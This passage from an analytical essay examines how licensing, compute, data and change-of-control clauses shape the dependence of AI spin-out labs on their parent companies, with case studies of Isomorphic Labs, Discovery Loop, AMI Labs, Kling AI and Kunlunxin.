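These results apply unevenly to AI labs. The Xerox finding about habits may apply fairly well, because it depends more on people than on equipment. Researchers who leave Google after twenty years take their ideas about useful products with them, and would probably do so even if Google sold them nothing.

The findings about money are harder to apply to AI spin-outs. In the alliances Lerner and Merges studied, cash let a small firm do without some of what its partner offered, or wait for better terms. A lab with plenty of cash still has to find a partner with data centres, and if guaranteed capacity is scarcer than capital, as Radical Ventures claims, cash will protect the lab less. The amounts are also far outside the range of the data. The average round in Katila and colleagues' sample was about $4 million, while Discovery Loop's first was $1.2 billion,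 some 300 times as much. Applied literally, Lerner and Merges's estimate implies that an extra $1.2 billion in assets would reduce the partner's control rights by more than nine. The same equation predicts only about ten for the partner of a firm with no assets, so a lab like Discovery Loop should give its backers almost none. That extrapolation is not credible without checking the contract.

Waiting is a poor defence for a lab that can't train its first model without a platform's chips. Discovery Loop, for example, took Alphabet's money in its first funding round. Secrecy also offers little protection when the partner has a licence to the technology, as Microsoft has to OpenAI's models. The link between manufacturing needs and corporate investors should apply better to AI labs, because a data centre, like a factory, is expensive, slow to build and usually controlled by a large company.

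In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2005) found that companies paying for biotechnology research tended to get the right to end the project and take over the product when the two sides couldn't specify a lead drug candidate beforehand. A lab that promises years of open-ended AI research also can't specify its results beforehand, so its platform might ask for the right to end the agreement and a claim on the results, especially if the platform is paying for the work and not just selling computing.

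The dataset closest to a platform market comes from the early internet. Elfenbein and Lerner (2003), in *Ownership and control rights in Internet portal alliances, 1995-1999*, examined more than 100 alliances between other firms and portals, the sites where many people then started browsing. They treat the agreements as incomplete contracts, which AI agreements usually are too. But portals mainly offered access to users, and a partner that lost that access could still build its product.

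## The clauses that create leverage and the clauses that limit it

Lerner and Merges counted the rights in each contract, but two companies that sign away the same right can end up in very different positions depending on the wording. Few AI labs publish their contracts, but two public documents from neighbouring fields show how wording has this effect.

One of these agreements is between the chipmaker Intel and Mobileye, which makes chips and software for driver assistance and self-driving cars. Intel owned all of Mobileye until Mobileye sold shares to the public in 2022. Their *Technology and Services Agreement* sets out who owns what they develop together after that sale. The form they filed with the US securities regulator is unsigned, so the final terms may differ in places. BamSEC, a database of company filings, also lists separate contracts between them on administration, employees,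 laser sensors and tax. Mobileye existed before Intel bought it, so it isn't a typical spin-out, but its radar work fits the description well because Mobileye hired radar engineers from Intel, and Intel licensed it technology that included some of those engineers' work.

The other document is Carnegie Mellon University's *License Agreement* (2024), the template behind the spin-off deal described earlier. Unlike a platform, a university doesn't sell cloud computing or control a sales channel, and it wants somebody to use its technology. The company must therefore do its best to bring the technology to market and keep it available, whereas a corporate parent might prefer the opposite. The template is also easier on young companies than the university's ordinary licence, because it omits the up-front payment and minimum annual royalty. It is an opening offer, and either side may propose changes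 to any provision.

### Field of use

Mobileye may use Intel's radar technology only in a particular radar product for driver assistance or self-driving in automobiles, defined as vehicles that people use mainly on public roads for transport and not for military purposes. Mobileye would therefore need a new written agreement with Intel to use the technology in a radar for drones or warehouse robots.

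A clause that limits a licence to one field affects which products a lab develops. Suppose a parent licenses a speech model to a lab for call centres, and the lab finds that it also works well for hospital dictation. The lab is not allowed to sell it for that use. Optional wording in Carnegie Mellon's template makes even creating derivatives (new work that builds on the licensed technology) outside the field a default, so the lab's experiment could itself breach the licence. The company would have 30 days after written notice to fix the default before the university could end the agreement.

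A lab can ask for a broad field, or for a list of neighbouring fields that it may add later at a price fixed now. It can also ask for the freedom to use other technology instead of the parent's. Apart from the radar restrictions, Intel and Mobileye each remain free to develop competing products independently or buy technology from others. Mobileye could in principle design a drone radar from scratch, although it might struggle to prove that former Intel engineers had used nothing they learned at Intel.

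### Exclusivity in both directions

Intel's licences to Mobileye are non-exclusive, so Intel can license the same technology to Mobileye's competitors. Intel promised Mobileye not to sell a competing car radar, but the promise is narrow. It covers a radar with 48 by 48 virtual channels that implements an entire specification attached to the contract. On a literal reading, Intel could sell a radar that lacks one of the specified functions. The promise also excludes any company Intel buys and Intel's business of making chips for others. It lasts for five years or until three years after Intel gives up control of Mobileye, whichever comes first.

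AI labs usually worry more about exclusivity promises they make to a platform than about those the platform makes to them. A lab that agrees to buy computing from only one platform, or to sell through only one channel, restricts which suppliers and customers it can deal with. It can limit the restriction with an end date, exceptions for certain customers, and a release if the platform fails to deliver the promised capacity.

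A licensor can also take away exclusivity without reducing what the company owes. If a company misses a payment, Carnegie Mellon may make its licence non-exclusive and still charge the higher royalty for an exclusive one.

### Who owns the improvements

A grant-back requires a licensee to license its own improvements back to the licensor. Intel's agreement with Mobileye goes further by giving Intel ownership, without paying, of any improvements Mobileye's engineers make to Intel's radar technology, even outside joint projects. Mobileye may use these improvements free of charge, but only in the permitted car products. Mobileye therefore has less reason to pay for the research, because improvements it could otherwise have taken elsewhere are mostly useful within its relationship with Intel.

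Mobileye must tell Intel about any radar invention as soon as an inventor submits it internally. This duty lasts until five years after Mobileye completes its last radar product. Mobileye also needs approval from the head of Intel's patent group before it files a patent application based on the licensed technology.

The agreement makes an exception for AI. If Mobileye's staff alone collect radar training data after the share sale, or train AI models on it, Mobileye gets the copyrights and trade secrets back, but Intel keeps the patents. The exception covers only work done before the agreement ends, while Mobileye's duty to hand over improvements lasts as long as the patent restriction. A model that Mobileye trained after the agreement ended could therefore belong to Intel if it counted as an improvement to Intel's radar technology. Perhaps neither company intended this odd result.

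Under Carnegie Mellon's template, the company owns everything it builds on the university's technology, except for fixes to bugs in the original. But the improved software may still contain the university's code, and the right to use that code ends with the licence, so a company that lost its licence could own an improvement it wasn't allowed to use. Mobileye doesn't own most of its radar improvements, but its licence to use them survives the end of the agreement. Mobileye's terms could be better for a lab that may want to leave.

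Intel and Mobileye take turns choosing which patents to own for joint inventions outside Intel's core fields, and each gets a permanent licence to the patents the other chose. They can also agree in advance that Intel will hand over improvements to specific Mobileye technology, whoever makes them. A lab could reasonably ask its parent for both terms.

### Access to later versions

Carnegie Mellon licenses its technology "as is" on the day of signing, and Intel has no duty to grant Mobileye any further licences. These limits may matter less for a radar design that stays useful for years than for an AI model, which goes out of date faster. A lab also often doesn't have a copy of the model it uses. Unless the parent hands over the weights so that the lab can run the model on its own machines, the lab has to send requests to the parent's servers, and the parent decides when the model stops working.

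Model providers routinely retire old models, even when there is no dispute. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice before retiring these models. GPT-5's earliest listed version dates from August 2025, so a lab that adopted it then would have had about 16 months to use it. Versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own data, stop working on the same day, so a lab would have to repeat the fine-tuning on another model. A lab that moved from GPT-5 mini to the recommended replacement would see its input price quadruple and its output price rise by 150 percent, though a cheaper model may be good enough for some uses.

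Google planned to retire two older Gemini models by redirecting their requests to newer ones from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A lab's product would keep running, but its answers could change, so a company selling medical software might have to retest it.

A lab that builds on its parent's model instead of training its own can ask for each new version on the day the parent's own products get it, and for a minimum number of years of support. It can also ask the parent to leave a copy of the weights with a third party, which would release them to the lab if the parent stopped supplying the model. The copy protects the lab against a sudden withdrawal, but after a year or two it may be too old to compete.

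### Computing commitments and credits

Neither document has a clause on computing. The nearest equivalent is in Intel and Mobileye's *LiDAR Product Collaboration Agreement*, under which Intel makes a light-based chip for laser sensors and sells it to Mobileye. The technology agreement gives Mobileye no right to make laser-sensor hardware itself or have another manufacturer make it. If Intel stopped production, Mobileye would need both a new factory and the legal right to produce the chip there.

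Software can also tie an AI lab to one supplier. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and code written for one maker's chips may need months of work before it runs well on another's. Credits make this dependence more likely. They give a lab discounts or free computing from a single supplier, usually with a deadline for using them, so a young lab tends to build its systems with that supplier.

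A minimum commitment makes leaving expensive. Suppose a lab promises to spend $300 million with a platform over three years and has spent $160 million by the end of the second. It owes another $140 million in the third year whether or not it uses the computing. If it moves $60 million of work to a rival, it may have to pay for that work twice. The right to carry unused spending into later years or to resell capacity would help. The lab should also be able to reduce its commitment when the platform delivers late.

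### Data and confidentiality

Carnegie Mellon treats almost any unpublished information about the licensed technology as confidential. The duty to keep it confidential lasts until three years after the licence ends or the last patent expires, whichever is later. When the licence ends, the company must return everything that contains confidential information and keep no copies.

A company that has trained a model on confidential documents can return them, but it can't easily remove what the model learned. It is unclear whether such a model "contains" the confidential information. A lab that can't show which data went into its model might have to stop using it.

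Restrictions on the use of a model's outputs can also give the parent leverage. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on their outputs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI regards this as a breach of its terms. A spin-out might do something similar with permission, for example by having its parent's model label its training data. Unless the contract covers what happens after the relationship ends, the parent could argue that the permission ended with it.

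The simplest protection is a term that lets the lab keep using any model it trained lawfully while the contract was in force. The lab also needs records that show where its data came from. Contracts normally use a definition of "residuals" to let staff go on using what they remember. Intel and Mobileye's services agreement defines residuals as ideas and know-how in the unaided memories of people who have seen the other company's materials. That definition probably wouldn't cover a model, since weights are not a person's memory.

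The lab also gives the parent information. Carnegie Mellon receives yearly financial statements and the company's plans, including sales projections. A parent that competed with its spin-out could use this information to its advantage. The university promises to use it only to monitor and enforce the licence, and a lab should want at least the same promise from a corporate parent.

### Staff on loan

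Intel may second, or lend, its engineers to Mobileye, but they remain Intel employees, and Intel has sole discretion over where they work. It could recall them unless it had promised otherwise in a project document. Most of what they create counts as Mobileye's work for ownership purposes, but Intel still ends up owning anything in its core fields.

A non-solicitation clause, a promise not to recruit the other side's staff, could prevent a lab from hiring the engineers who know its systems best. The lab can ask for an exception for people on loan to it, and for several months' notice before the parent recalls them. The main text of Intel and Mobileye's technology agreement has no such clause, but most staff terms would be in their separate *Employee Matters Agreement* (2022).

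Carnegie Mellon also makes hiring slightly harder. An inventor of the technology who joins the company full-time or buys shares within two years must give up their personal share of the university's income from the licence.

### Consent and first refusal

A consent right lets one side block a decision by the other. Under Carnegie Mellon's template, the company needs written permission to sublicense the technology to anyone except its ordinary customers. Such a clause could determine how an AI lab sells its product, because a cloud company that hosts and resells the lab's model may need a sublicence. A deadline after which silence counts as consent would stop a parent from blocking a deal by doing nothing. A list of acceptable reasons for refusal, or of partners approved in advance, would also limit the parent's power to block deals.

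Mobileye (2026) disclosed in January that Intel had approved its purchase of Mentee, a company that Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, co-founded and chairs. Intel approved the deal under Mobileye's charter, as the only holder of a special class of shares, not under the technology agreement. Because Intel gave its approval, the case doesn't show that its consent right changed any decision.

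A lab whose platform has a right of first refusal can still invite bids, but a rival cloud provider may be reluctant to spend months preparing an offer that the platform can match at the last minute. Rivals are less likely to be deterred if the platform has only a few weeks to respond and must match every term, including delivery dates.

An option is stronger because the holder can buy at an agreed price without waiting for another bidder. In April 2026, SpaceX and Cursor, an AI coding tool, announced a partnership that gave Cursor access to computing from SpaceX and xAI. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee. In June it chose to buy, and it completed the purchase in August.

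### Change of control

A change-of-control clause lets one side end or alter a contract if the other is sold or merged. The definition of "control" can be broad. In Carnegie Mellon's template, the clause applies once people other than the founding inventors own half of the company, so a lab might trigger it in an ordinary funding round without being sold. The licence would continue, but the royalty-free period would end and the company would have to start repaying patent costs.

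Mobileye has better protection because its licences from Intel continue even if Intel gives up control. It could still lose access to other companies' technology, which Intel can share with it only while Mobileye is its subsidiary. Mobileye also can't transfer the agreement without Intel's consent. A buyer that wanted only the radar business would need that consent, but a buyer of shares in Mobileye's parent company probably wouldn't, because Mobileye would still hold the contract.

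OpenAI's contract with Cursor had a harsher clause, which gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, according to its post *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Cursor is a customer of OpenAI, not a spin-out, but a parent could put the same clause in a spin-out's licence. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said this was the longest notice the contract provided. Cursor would get no new models during those 76 days.

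OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It cited xAI's admitted breach and an earlier one by Twitter. SpaceX now owns both companies. SpaceX also competes with OpenAI, which Musk had sued, so trust may not have been the only reason.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of user traffic. He had an incentive to reassure customers, but Cursor also offered models from several other suppliers, and Anthropic promised it more computing for Claude. A lab built on one parent's model would have been in far more trouble. Even Cursor's substitutes were incomplete. Users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts for chat and agent requests, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this wouldn't have worked for autocomplete or background agents.

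The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the deal includes OpenAI's most advanced models and stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

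OpenAI exercised its right only as far as giving notice, and three months later it had better contractual protection. This suggests that the notice gave it leverage but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX may have hoped to sell computing to OpenAI. If either is right, OpenAI also had something to lose from a break.

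A lab that might one day be sold could ask that such a clause apply only when the buyer is a named competitor. It could also ask for a short deadline for the supplier's decision and a much longer notice period than Cursor had.

### Termination and what survives it

Intel and Mobileye's agreement runs for two years after the share sale and then renews yearly. Either company can stop a renewal for any reason with 90 days' notice. If one accuses the other of a serious breach, they generally have to try 30 days of talks and then 60 days of mediation before the accuser can end the agreement. A lab with similar terms would have some time to find alternatives, but not much.

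When the agreement ends, Mobileye loses its licence to use Intel's technology for joint development but keeps the radar licences and the licences to patents from joint projects. The restrictions on patents and improvements also continue, so Mobileye would remain partly tied to Intel even after a complete break.

Carnegie Mellon can end a spin-off's licence by written notice after a missed payment, without allowing the company time to pay. The company then loses the right to use the technology but must still meet its confidentiality duties and pay its outstanding bills. The university can also end the licence for any of its patents that the company challenges, which may discourage the company from going to court. If the challenge fails, the royalty rate doubles. Intel and Mobileye, by contrast, each keep the right to challenge patents on joint work that they have transferred to the other.

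For most labs, the most useful protection is a wind-down period after the contract ends, during which the parent must keep supplying them at existing prices.

### An exit plan for an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Larch makes software that writes up doctors' consultations. It built its model on its parent's base model, trained it partly on the parent's outputs, and runs it on the parent's chips. It also borrows six of the parent's engineers and finds most of its customers through the parent's online marketplace. The parent then gives three months' notice that it won't renew the contract.

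| What Larch must replace | Time needed | Term that lets it operate meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2 months to sign with a new cloud, then 4 to adapt the software to its chips | Wind-down supply at existing prices |
| Training data from the parent | 5 months | Right to keep using the data |
| The model | 3 months, once the software and data are ready | Right to take a copy and keep running it |
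| Six borrowed engineers | 6 months to recruit | Right to keep them during the move, or to hire them |
| The sales channel | 2 months to test the new product and move customers, once the model is ready | Continued listing on the marketplace |
| Patents | Perhaps impossible to replace | A licence that survives termination |

Larch can look for a new cloud and collect data at the same time. It has the data after five months and working software after six. Training the new model takes until month nine, and moving the customers takes until month eleven. If the parent stops supply at the end of month three, Larch has nothing to sell for eight months. At $4 million a month, it would lose $32 million in sales, even if every customer came back.

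The parent could make this worse by recalling the engineers at month three, one month into the four-month job of adapting the software. If the patent licence doesn't survive, the parent might also be able to sue Larch, even after Larch has replaced everything else.

A wind-down clause that continued supply for a year after notice would cover the whole move. Without one, Larch would have to ask for an extension, and the parent could set the price. Cursor's owner in effect received such an extension.

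Larch could also have shortened the move. If its software already ran on the new cloud's chips, it would still have to wait for the data, so the move would take ten months. If it had the right to keep its model but still had to adapt the software, the move would take eight. With both compatible software and the right to keep its model, it could sign with the new cloud in two months and move its customers in another two. It would then need only a one-month extension to its notice period, which should be much easier to get.

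## Current spin-outs: Isomorphic Labs, Discovery Loop, AMI Labs, Kling AI and Kunlunxin

To draw up a plan like Larch's for a real lab, an outsider would need its contracts, which companies rarely publish. How much they reveal depends largely on where the parent's shares are listed, and the length of a document doesn't indicate how dependent the spin-out is. Hong Kong's stock exchange requires listed companies to announce large deals and deals with insiders, so Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026) describes the plans for Kling AI over 38 pages. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two memos Pichai and Hassabis sent to Google staff in August 2026, has only one sentence on Google's future dealings with Discovery Loop.

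### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs spun out of DeepMind in 2021 to design drugs with AI. It built on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists judge which molecules might fit it.

Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in 2025 and another $2.1 billion in May 2026, in rounds that brought in outside investors. It can use that money to hire staff and buy computing without asking Alphabet to pay, but it still can't get a licence if the owner refuses to sell one. The size of the rounds also doesn't show how much of the company Alphabet still owns or on what terms Isomorphic uses Google's technology.

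A parent could also favour its spin-out by refusing to license a technology to anyone else, and AlphaFold 3 may be an example. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic developed it together and announced it in May 2024. Its predecessor, which companies may use commercially, predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how a protein binds to small molecules, which is closer to what a drug designer needs to know. When DeepMind released the code in November 2024, it allowed only non-commercial use and required academic researchers to apply for the trained model.

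Under those terms, a drug company couldn't run AlphaFold 3 on a commercial project, but it could hire Isomorphic, which had signed research deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024. The restriction therefore seems to benefit Isomorphic, although DeepMind may have had other reasons for it. Isomorphic helped to build the model, and it would have had less reason to pay for that work if its competitors could get the result for free. The bargaining example is similar, in that the parent would share its unreleased model only if it could limit what happened next.

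The advantage that the licence gives Isomorphic is hard to value. The same month that DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which they said was about as accurate and which companies may use commercially. A drug company with good engineers therefore had an alternative to hiring Isomorphic. Showing that the licence brought business to Isomorphic would require finding a drug company that asked DeepMind for commercial access, didn't get it, and went to Isomorphic as a result.

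The restriction on AlphaFold 3 could also make Isomorphic more dependent on DeepMind. If DeepMind opened the model to everyone, as it did with AlphaFold 2, Isomorphic would keep its own research but lose part of its head start. Alphabet has little reason to do this while it owns shares in Isomorphic, but the threat would become more credible if it sold most of them.

Until August 2026 Demis Hassabis was chief executive of both Google DeepMind, which supplied the technology, and Isomorphic, which used it. He then stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He kept the top job at Isomorphic and told staff he would be "leaning into" it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai, the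 chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

Different people now run the two companies day to day. If Isomorphic wanted early access to a new model, Kavukcuoglu would seem to be the natural person to decide. But the request would come from the chairman of his own unit, who still advises him on models and research. I expect it would be considered more favorably than a request from an ordinary Google customer.

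The shared post could also work against Isomorphic. If Isomorphic could save money by moving to another company's cloud, an outside chief executive would compare the prices, but one who is also Alphabet's chief scientist might not want to raise the subject. Semadeni found that spin-offs were less likely to take strategic actions when their chairman came from the parent, but those parents had handed their shares to the public, whereas Alphabet still has money in Isomorphic. Neither memo describes a decision that Isomorphic made differently because of Hassabis's other jobs.

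### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop's founders left Google, which became an investor in the company and a supplier to it. Pichai called the company independent. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. That status changes what the directors may consider when negotiating with Google, but it doesn't give the company more computing power.

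Accounts of the computing deal differ on how long it lasts. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Discovery Loop on its launch, describes a "long-term partnership with Alphabet for cloud and compute resources". GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend* reports that Google will supply computing for at least the first year. Both could be right, since a contract could run for five years but guarantee the amount or the price for only one. None of the accounts gives a price, a quantity or a minimum purchase.

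The difference matters because Google could use the lab's dependence on its equipment to demand better terms, a problem known as hold-up. If Google has fixed its terms for only one year, the two companies will have to bargain again around August 2027, when the lab will have a year of work running on that equipment.

Discovery Loop would have particular trouble with a gap in its supply of computing. Its product is a system in which AI agents propose experiments, run them and learn from the results. It had run more than 5,000 such loops by December 2026 to improve its own models and infrastructure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026). A drug company that loses its computers for a month can still do some laboratory work, but Discovery Loop is starting with machine learning, where experiments run on computers,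 and its 43 staff can't do them by hand.

*Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's claim that it built its own version-control system (software that tracks changes to code) and its own cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, within days of launching. These tools should make it easier for Discovery Loop to leave Google's platform. If the scheduler works on other companies' machines, the company has removed one obstacle to leaving. Code written for Google's chips would still need adapting, and it isn't clear how much of its code this affects.

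Alphabet probably owns only a small part of the company, though none of these accounts includes the size of its stake. Discovery Loop didn't disclose its valuation, but Stanciuc cites an August Business Insider report that it was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. At that valuation, the whole $1.2 billion round would have bought roughly 11 or 12 percent of the shares, and Alphabet shared the round with five other named firms and more than 200 individuals. Alphabet may also have received other shares as a founding investor, so its stake could exceed 12 percent. But if it paid the same price as everyone else, most of its influence must come from the computing.

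It is less clear what Google gets. Pichai wrote that the two companies would "collaborate on a research framework for ML systems and related infrastructure advances". The "framework" could be software that both companies use to build models, or an agreement that sets the rules for joint projects. If it is software, ownership of improvements will matter, because Discovery Loop's agents are meant to produce them. A term like the one in Intel's radar agreement with Mobileye would give Google any improvements to its technology that the agents found. There is no sign that Google asked for such a term, and Pichai's sentence is equally consistent with each company keeping its own work.

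Discovery Loop could also compete with its backer. The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026) lists chip design, biology, drug discovery and materials among the fields the company wants to enter after serving as its own first customer. Google designs chips and Isomorphic designs drugs. Parents often handle such overlap with a field-of-use clause. If Discovery Loop has one, it will probably stay out of some profitable field without a good technical reason. It is too early to tell, because by December the company had only started sharing early results with a small group of companies.

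### AMI Labs

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs to build "world models", AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Stanciuc reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was four months old. Meta is not an investor. The two companies discussed a partnership, but it isn't clear whether they signed one.

AMI Labs, useful here mainly as a comparison, raised about 86 percent as much as Discovery Loop, in the same year and at the same age, without investment from its founder's former employer. A famous enough founder doesn't seem to need that money. Discovery Loop probably didn't either, since two venture funds led its round. If so, Alphabet contributed computing that the other investors could not, which fits Radical Ventures' claim that guaranteed capacity is harder to get than capital.

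AMI Labs may still depend on Meta even after raising money. LeCun and his colleagues published much of their research while they worked at Meta, and anyone may read those papers, but Meta may still own the code, the data and any patents. A lab in this position has to either get a licence, possibly through a partnership, or redo the work from scratch. Important terms in any contract would be whether AMI Labs may use what the researchers built at Meta, and whether Meta gets anything before other customers do.

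The founders of these labs also have ties to one another. LeCun put his own money into Discovery Loop, and Oriol Vinyals, one of its founders, joined LeCun's new venture fund. Emerson thought weaker parties might respond to dependence by forming alliances. Two friends investing in each other's projects is much less than an alliance, but labs that know each other well could at least compare the terms cloud companies offer them.

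### Kling AI

Kling AI had barely begun to separate when Kuaishou filed its plans on 2 July 2026. Its assets and businesses sat in various parts of the Kuaishou group, and a company called Beijing Kling, which Kuaishou wholly owned, was to collect them. Kuaishou describes the transfer as a series of steps:

1. Beijing Kling hands any unrelated business to other Kuaishou companies, along with its staff, contracts and assets.
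2. It buys four other group companies, and a Hong Kong holding company that Kuaishou owns takes over Beijing Kling itself.
3. Kuaishou gradually moves the Kling assets and businesses into Beijing Kling and its subsidiaries.
4. Once the Chinese authorities approve the investment abroad, a subsidiary of Beijing Kling buys the company that runs Kling's business overseas.

The parties base the prices on an independent valuation. Kuaishou controls the buyer and the sellers, so the valuation is one of the few safeguards against its overcharging Kling. The group must finish within nine months of the last date on which investors may pay. That date is 30 October 2026 unless the investors move it, so the deadline should be 30 July 2027.

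The plan for staff is less specific, and the filing doesn't state how many people will move. Before investors pay, Kling must have its key staff sign contracts that give it ownership of their inventions and bar them from competing for two years after they leave. Under two of its three share schemes, Kling can also give shares or options to employees of other Kuaishou companies. That would be a sensible way to reward people at the parent who keep helping Kling, although the filing doesn't mention any such arrangement.

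#### Who would control it

Investors agreed to pay up to $3 billion for 16.67 percent of the enlarged company, and the share schemes may account for another 15 percent. Kuaishou would keep the remaining 68.33 percent. Kuaishou's *Updates to the Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions* (2026), filed on 31 August, confirmed that the round was fully subscribed. The state-backed China Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund had taken RMB1.4 billion of it. Several other investors changed their amounts, but Kuaishou's planned share stayed the same.

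Kuaishou's share of the votes would be lower, at about 53.8 percent. Kling's chief executive, Gai Kun, would own 3 percent of the shares but hold 23.62 percent of the votes, because each of his shares carries ten votes. He also has options on another 1 percent that he could turn into ten-vote shares. If he did, his votes would rise to about 29 percent and Kuaishou's would fall to just over 50 percent. The agreement limits the ten-vote shares to 4 percent of the company. With a 5 percent limit, Kuaishou could have lost its majority, so I suspect the limit was chosen with that in mind.

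Gai would have a bigger say than most heads of subsidiaries, but he would lose his extra votes if he stopped being chief executive, so anyone with the power to remove him could also end that advantage.

Certain important decisions require the consent of outside investors who together hold more than half of the round. The largest of them invested RMB1.69 billion, about 8 percent of the total, so a majority would require a sizeable group. The filing calls these consent rights "customary" and doesn't list the decisions they cover.

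Kuaishou says that it will "retain overall strategic control". With most of the votes, it should be able to.

#### If the plan fails

The investors can make Kling buy back their shares if it hasn't listed on a stock exchange by 30 October 2031. They can also do so if it misses the deadline for buying the overseas company, obtaining its telecommunications licence or registering its AI models with the authorities, unless the law turns out not to require the licence or the registration. They have twelve months after either event to request the buyback. If Kling has already applied to list when the 2031 deadline arrives, they must wait until the application fails or has taken more than a year.

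Investors who asked for their money back would be owed what they paid plus 8 percent simple interest a year, adjusted for dividends. If they all did so after five years, and Kling had paid no dividends, it would owe them about $4.2 billion, which is more than eight years of revenue at the March 2026 rate of $500 million a year. Kling lost RMB1.9 billion in 2025 and ended the year with slightly more debts than assets, before the new money came in. If the investors left because the restructuring failed, Kling would owe less, perhaps $3.2 billion, and would probably still have most of the cash.

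Kling and its subsidiaries owe this money, and the filing describes no guarantee from Kuaishou. But Kling's ability to meet the first deadline depends partly on Kuaishou's cooperation in the transfer. One of Kuaishou's companies can also end the restructuring agreement alone if the agreement can no longer achieve its purpose, or if ending it is "otherwise necessary". In theory, Kuaishou could fail to deliver the assets and Kling and its subsidiaries would still owe the money.

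I doubt that Kuaishou would do this on purpose. It will own two thirds of Kling and include all of Kling's results in its own accounts, so it would be hurting itself. If the investors took their money back and Kling cancelled their shares, Kuaishou's stake would rise from 68.33 to about 82 percent, but of a much poorer company. The greater risk for Kling is that Kuaishou's managers have other priorities and let the transfer run late. The investors can extend the deadline, and probably would if Kling were doing well.

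The redemption rights also influence what Kling works on, without any instruction from Kuaishou. Because Kling must list within five years, it has a reason to favour products that sell soon over research that might take ten years to make money.

#### What Kling still gets from Kuaishou

Neither filing describes a continuing licence, a computing contract or a services agreement between Kuaishou and Kling. Such agreements may exist, or the transfer may make some of them unnecessary, since Kling would not need a licence to use any models it owns outright.

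Access to data is harder to settle through an asset transfer. Kuaishou, which runs one of China's big video platforms, says that Kling draws on its parent's expertise in processing video. Training a video model takes a great many videos, and new ones constantly arrive on Kuaishou's platform. The filing doesn't say whether Kling may keep training on them. If it may not, or if Kuaishou can withdraw permission, Kling could own every asset on the transfer list and still depend on Kuaishou for the next version of its model.

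Kuaishou has promised Kling that it won't control any other company whose main business is video-generation models. The promise runs from the end of the restructuring until at least 2 July 2031, and continues after that for as long as Kuaishou has a controlling stake in Kling. This protects Kling better than a fixed end date would, because Kuaishou has the most power over Kling while it holds that stake.

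Kuaishou's main business is a social platform, so a literal reading of its promise would allow it to develop a video model within that business. It could also buy a minority stake in a rival of Kling or use a rival's model in its own app. The filing does not require Kuaishou to buy anything from Kling.

#### Interests on both sides

Cheng Yixiao chairs both Kuaishou and Beijing Kling. He received 1 percent of Kling free, a stake worth about $180 million at the price investors paid. He can't sell the shares for at least three years or before Kling lists, and he may have to return them if he leaves Kling within six years. The shares give him a personal reason to protect Kling's interests when they differ from Kuaishou's, whereas without them one would expect him to side with the parent. Hassabis may have a similar stake in Isomorphic, but Alphabet's memos don't cover his pay.

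Two of Kuaishou's independent directors, Zhang Fei and Lu Rong, also have an interest in Kling through investment companies. Each company's investment is about RMB102 million, after Zhang's increased its amount in August. Independent directors normally help check that a parent's deals with its own insiders are fair, but these two now have a financial interest in the other side of any deal with Kling. They abstained when Kuaishou's board voted on the investment. Abstaining would work as a protection only if they kept doing it, and that would leave Kuaishou with fewer independent directors to examine each deal.

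Tencent, which already owned a substantial stake in Kuaishou, also invested about RMB1.36 billion in Kling through two companies. Alibaba's cloud business invested the same amount, and Baidu invested about RMB341 million. Each would hold less than 1 percent of Kling's votes, but Kling now has shareholders that sell computing and might want it as a customer. Kling could approach them if Kuaishou offered poor terms, though nothing in the filings suggests that any of them has promised it capacity.

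### Kunlunxin

Kunlunxin makes AI chips and the systems that run on them. Its parent, Baidu, is a Chinese search and AI company that needs large numbers of such chips. A chip company can therefore depend on its parent's continued purchases, whereas a lab depends on its parent's continued supply.

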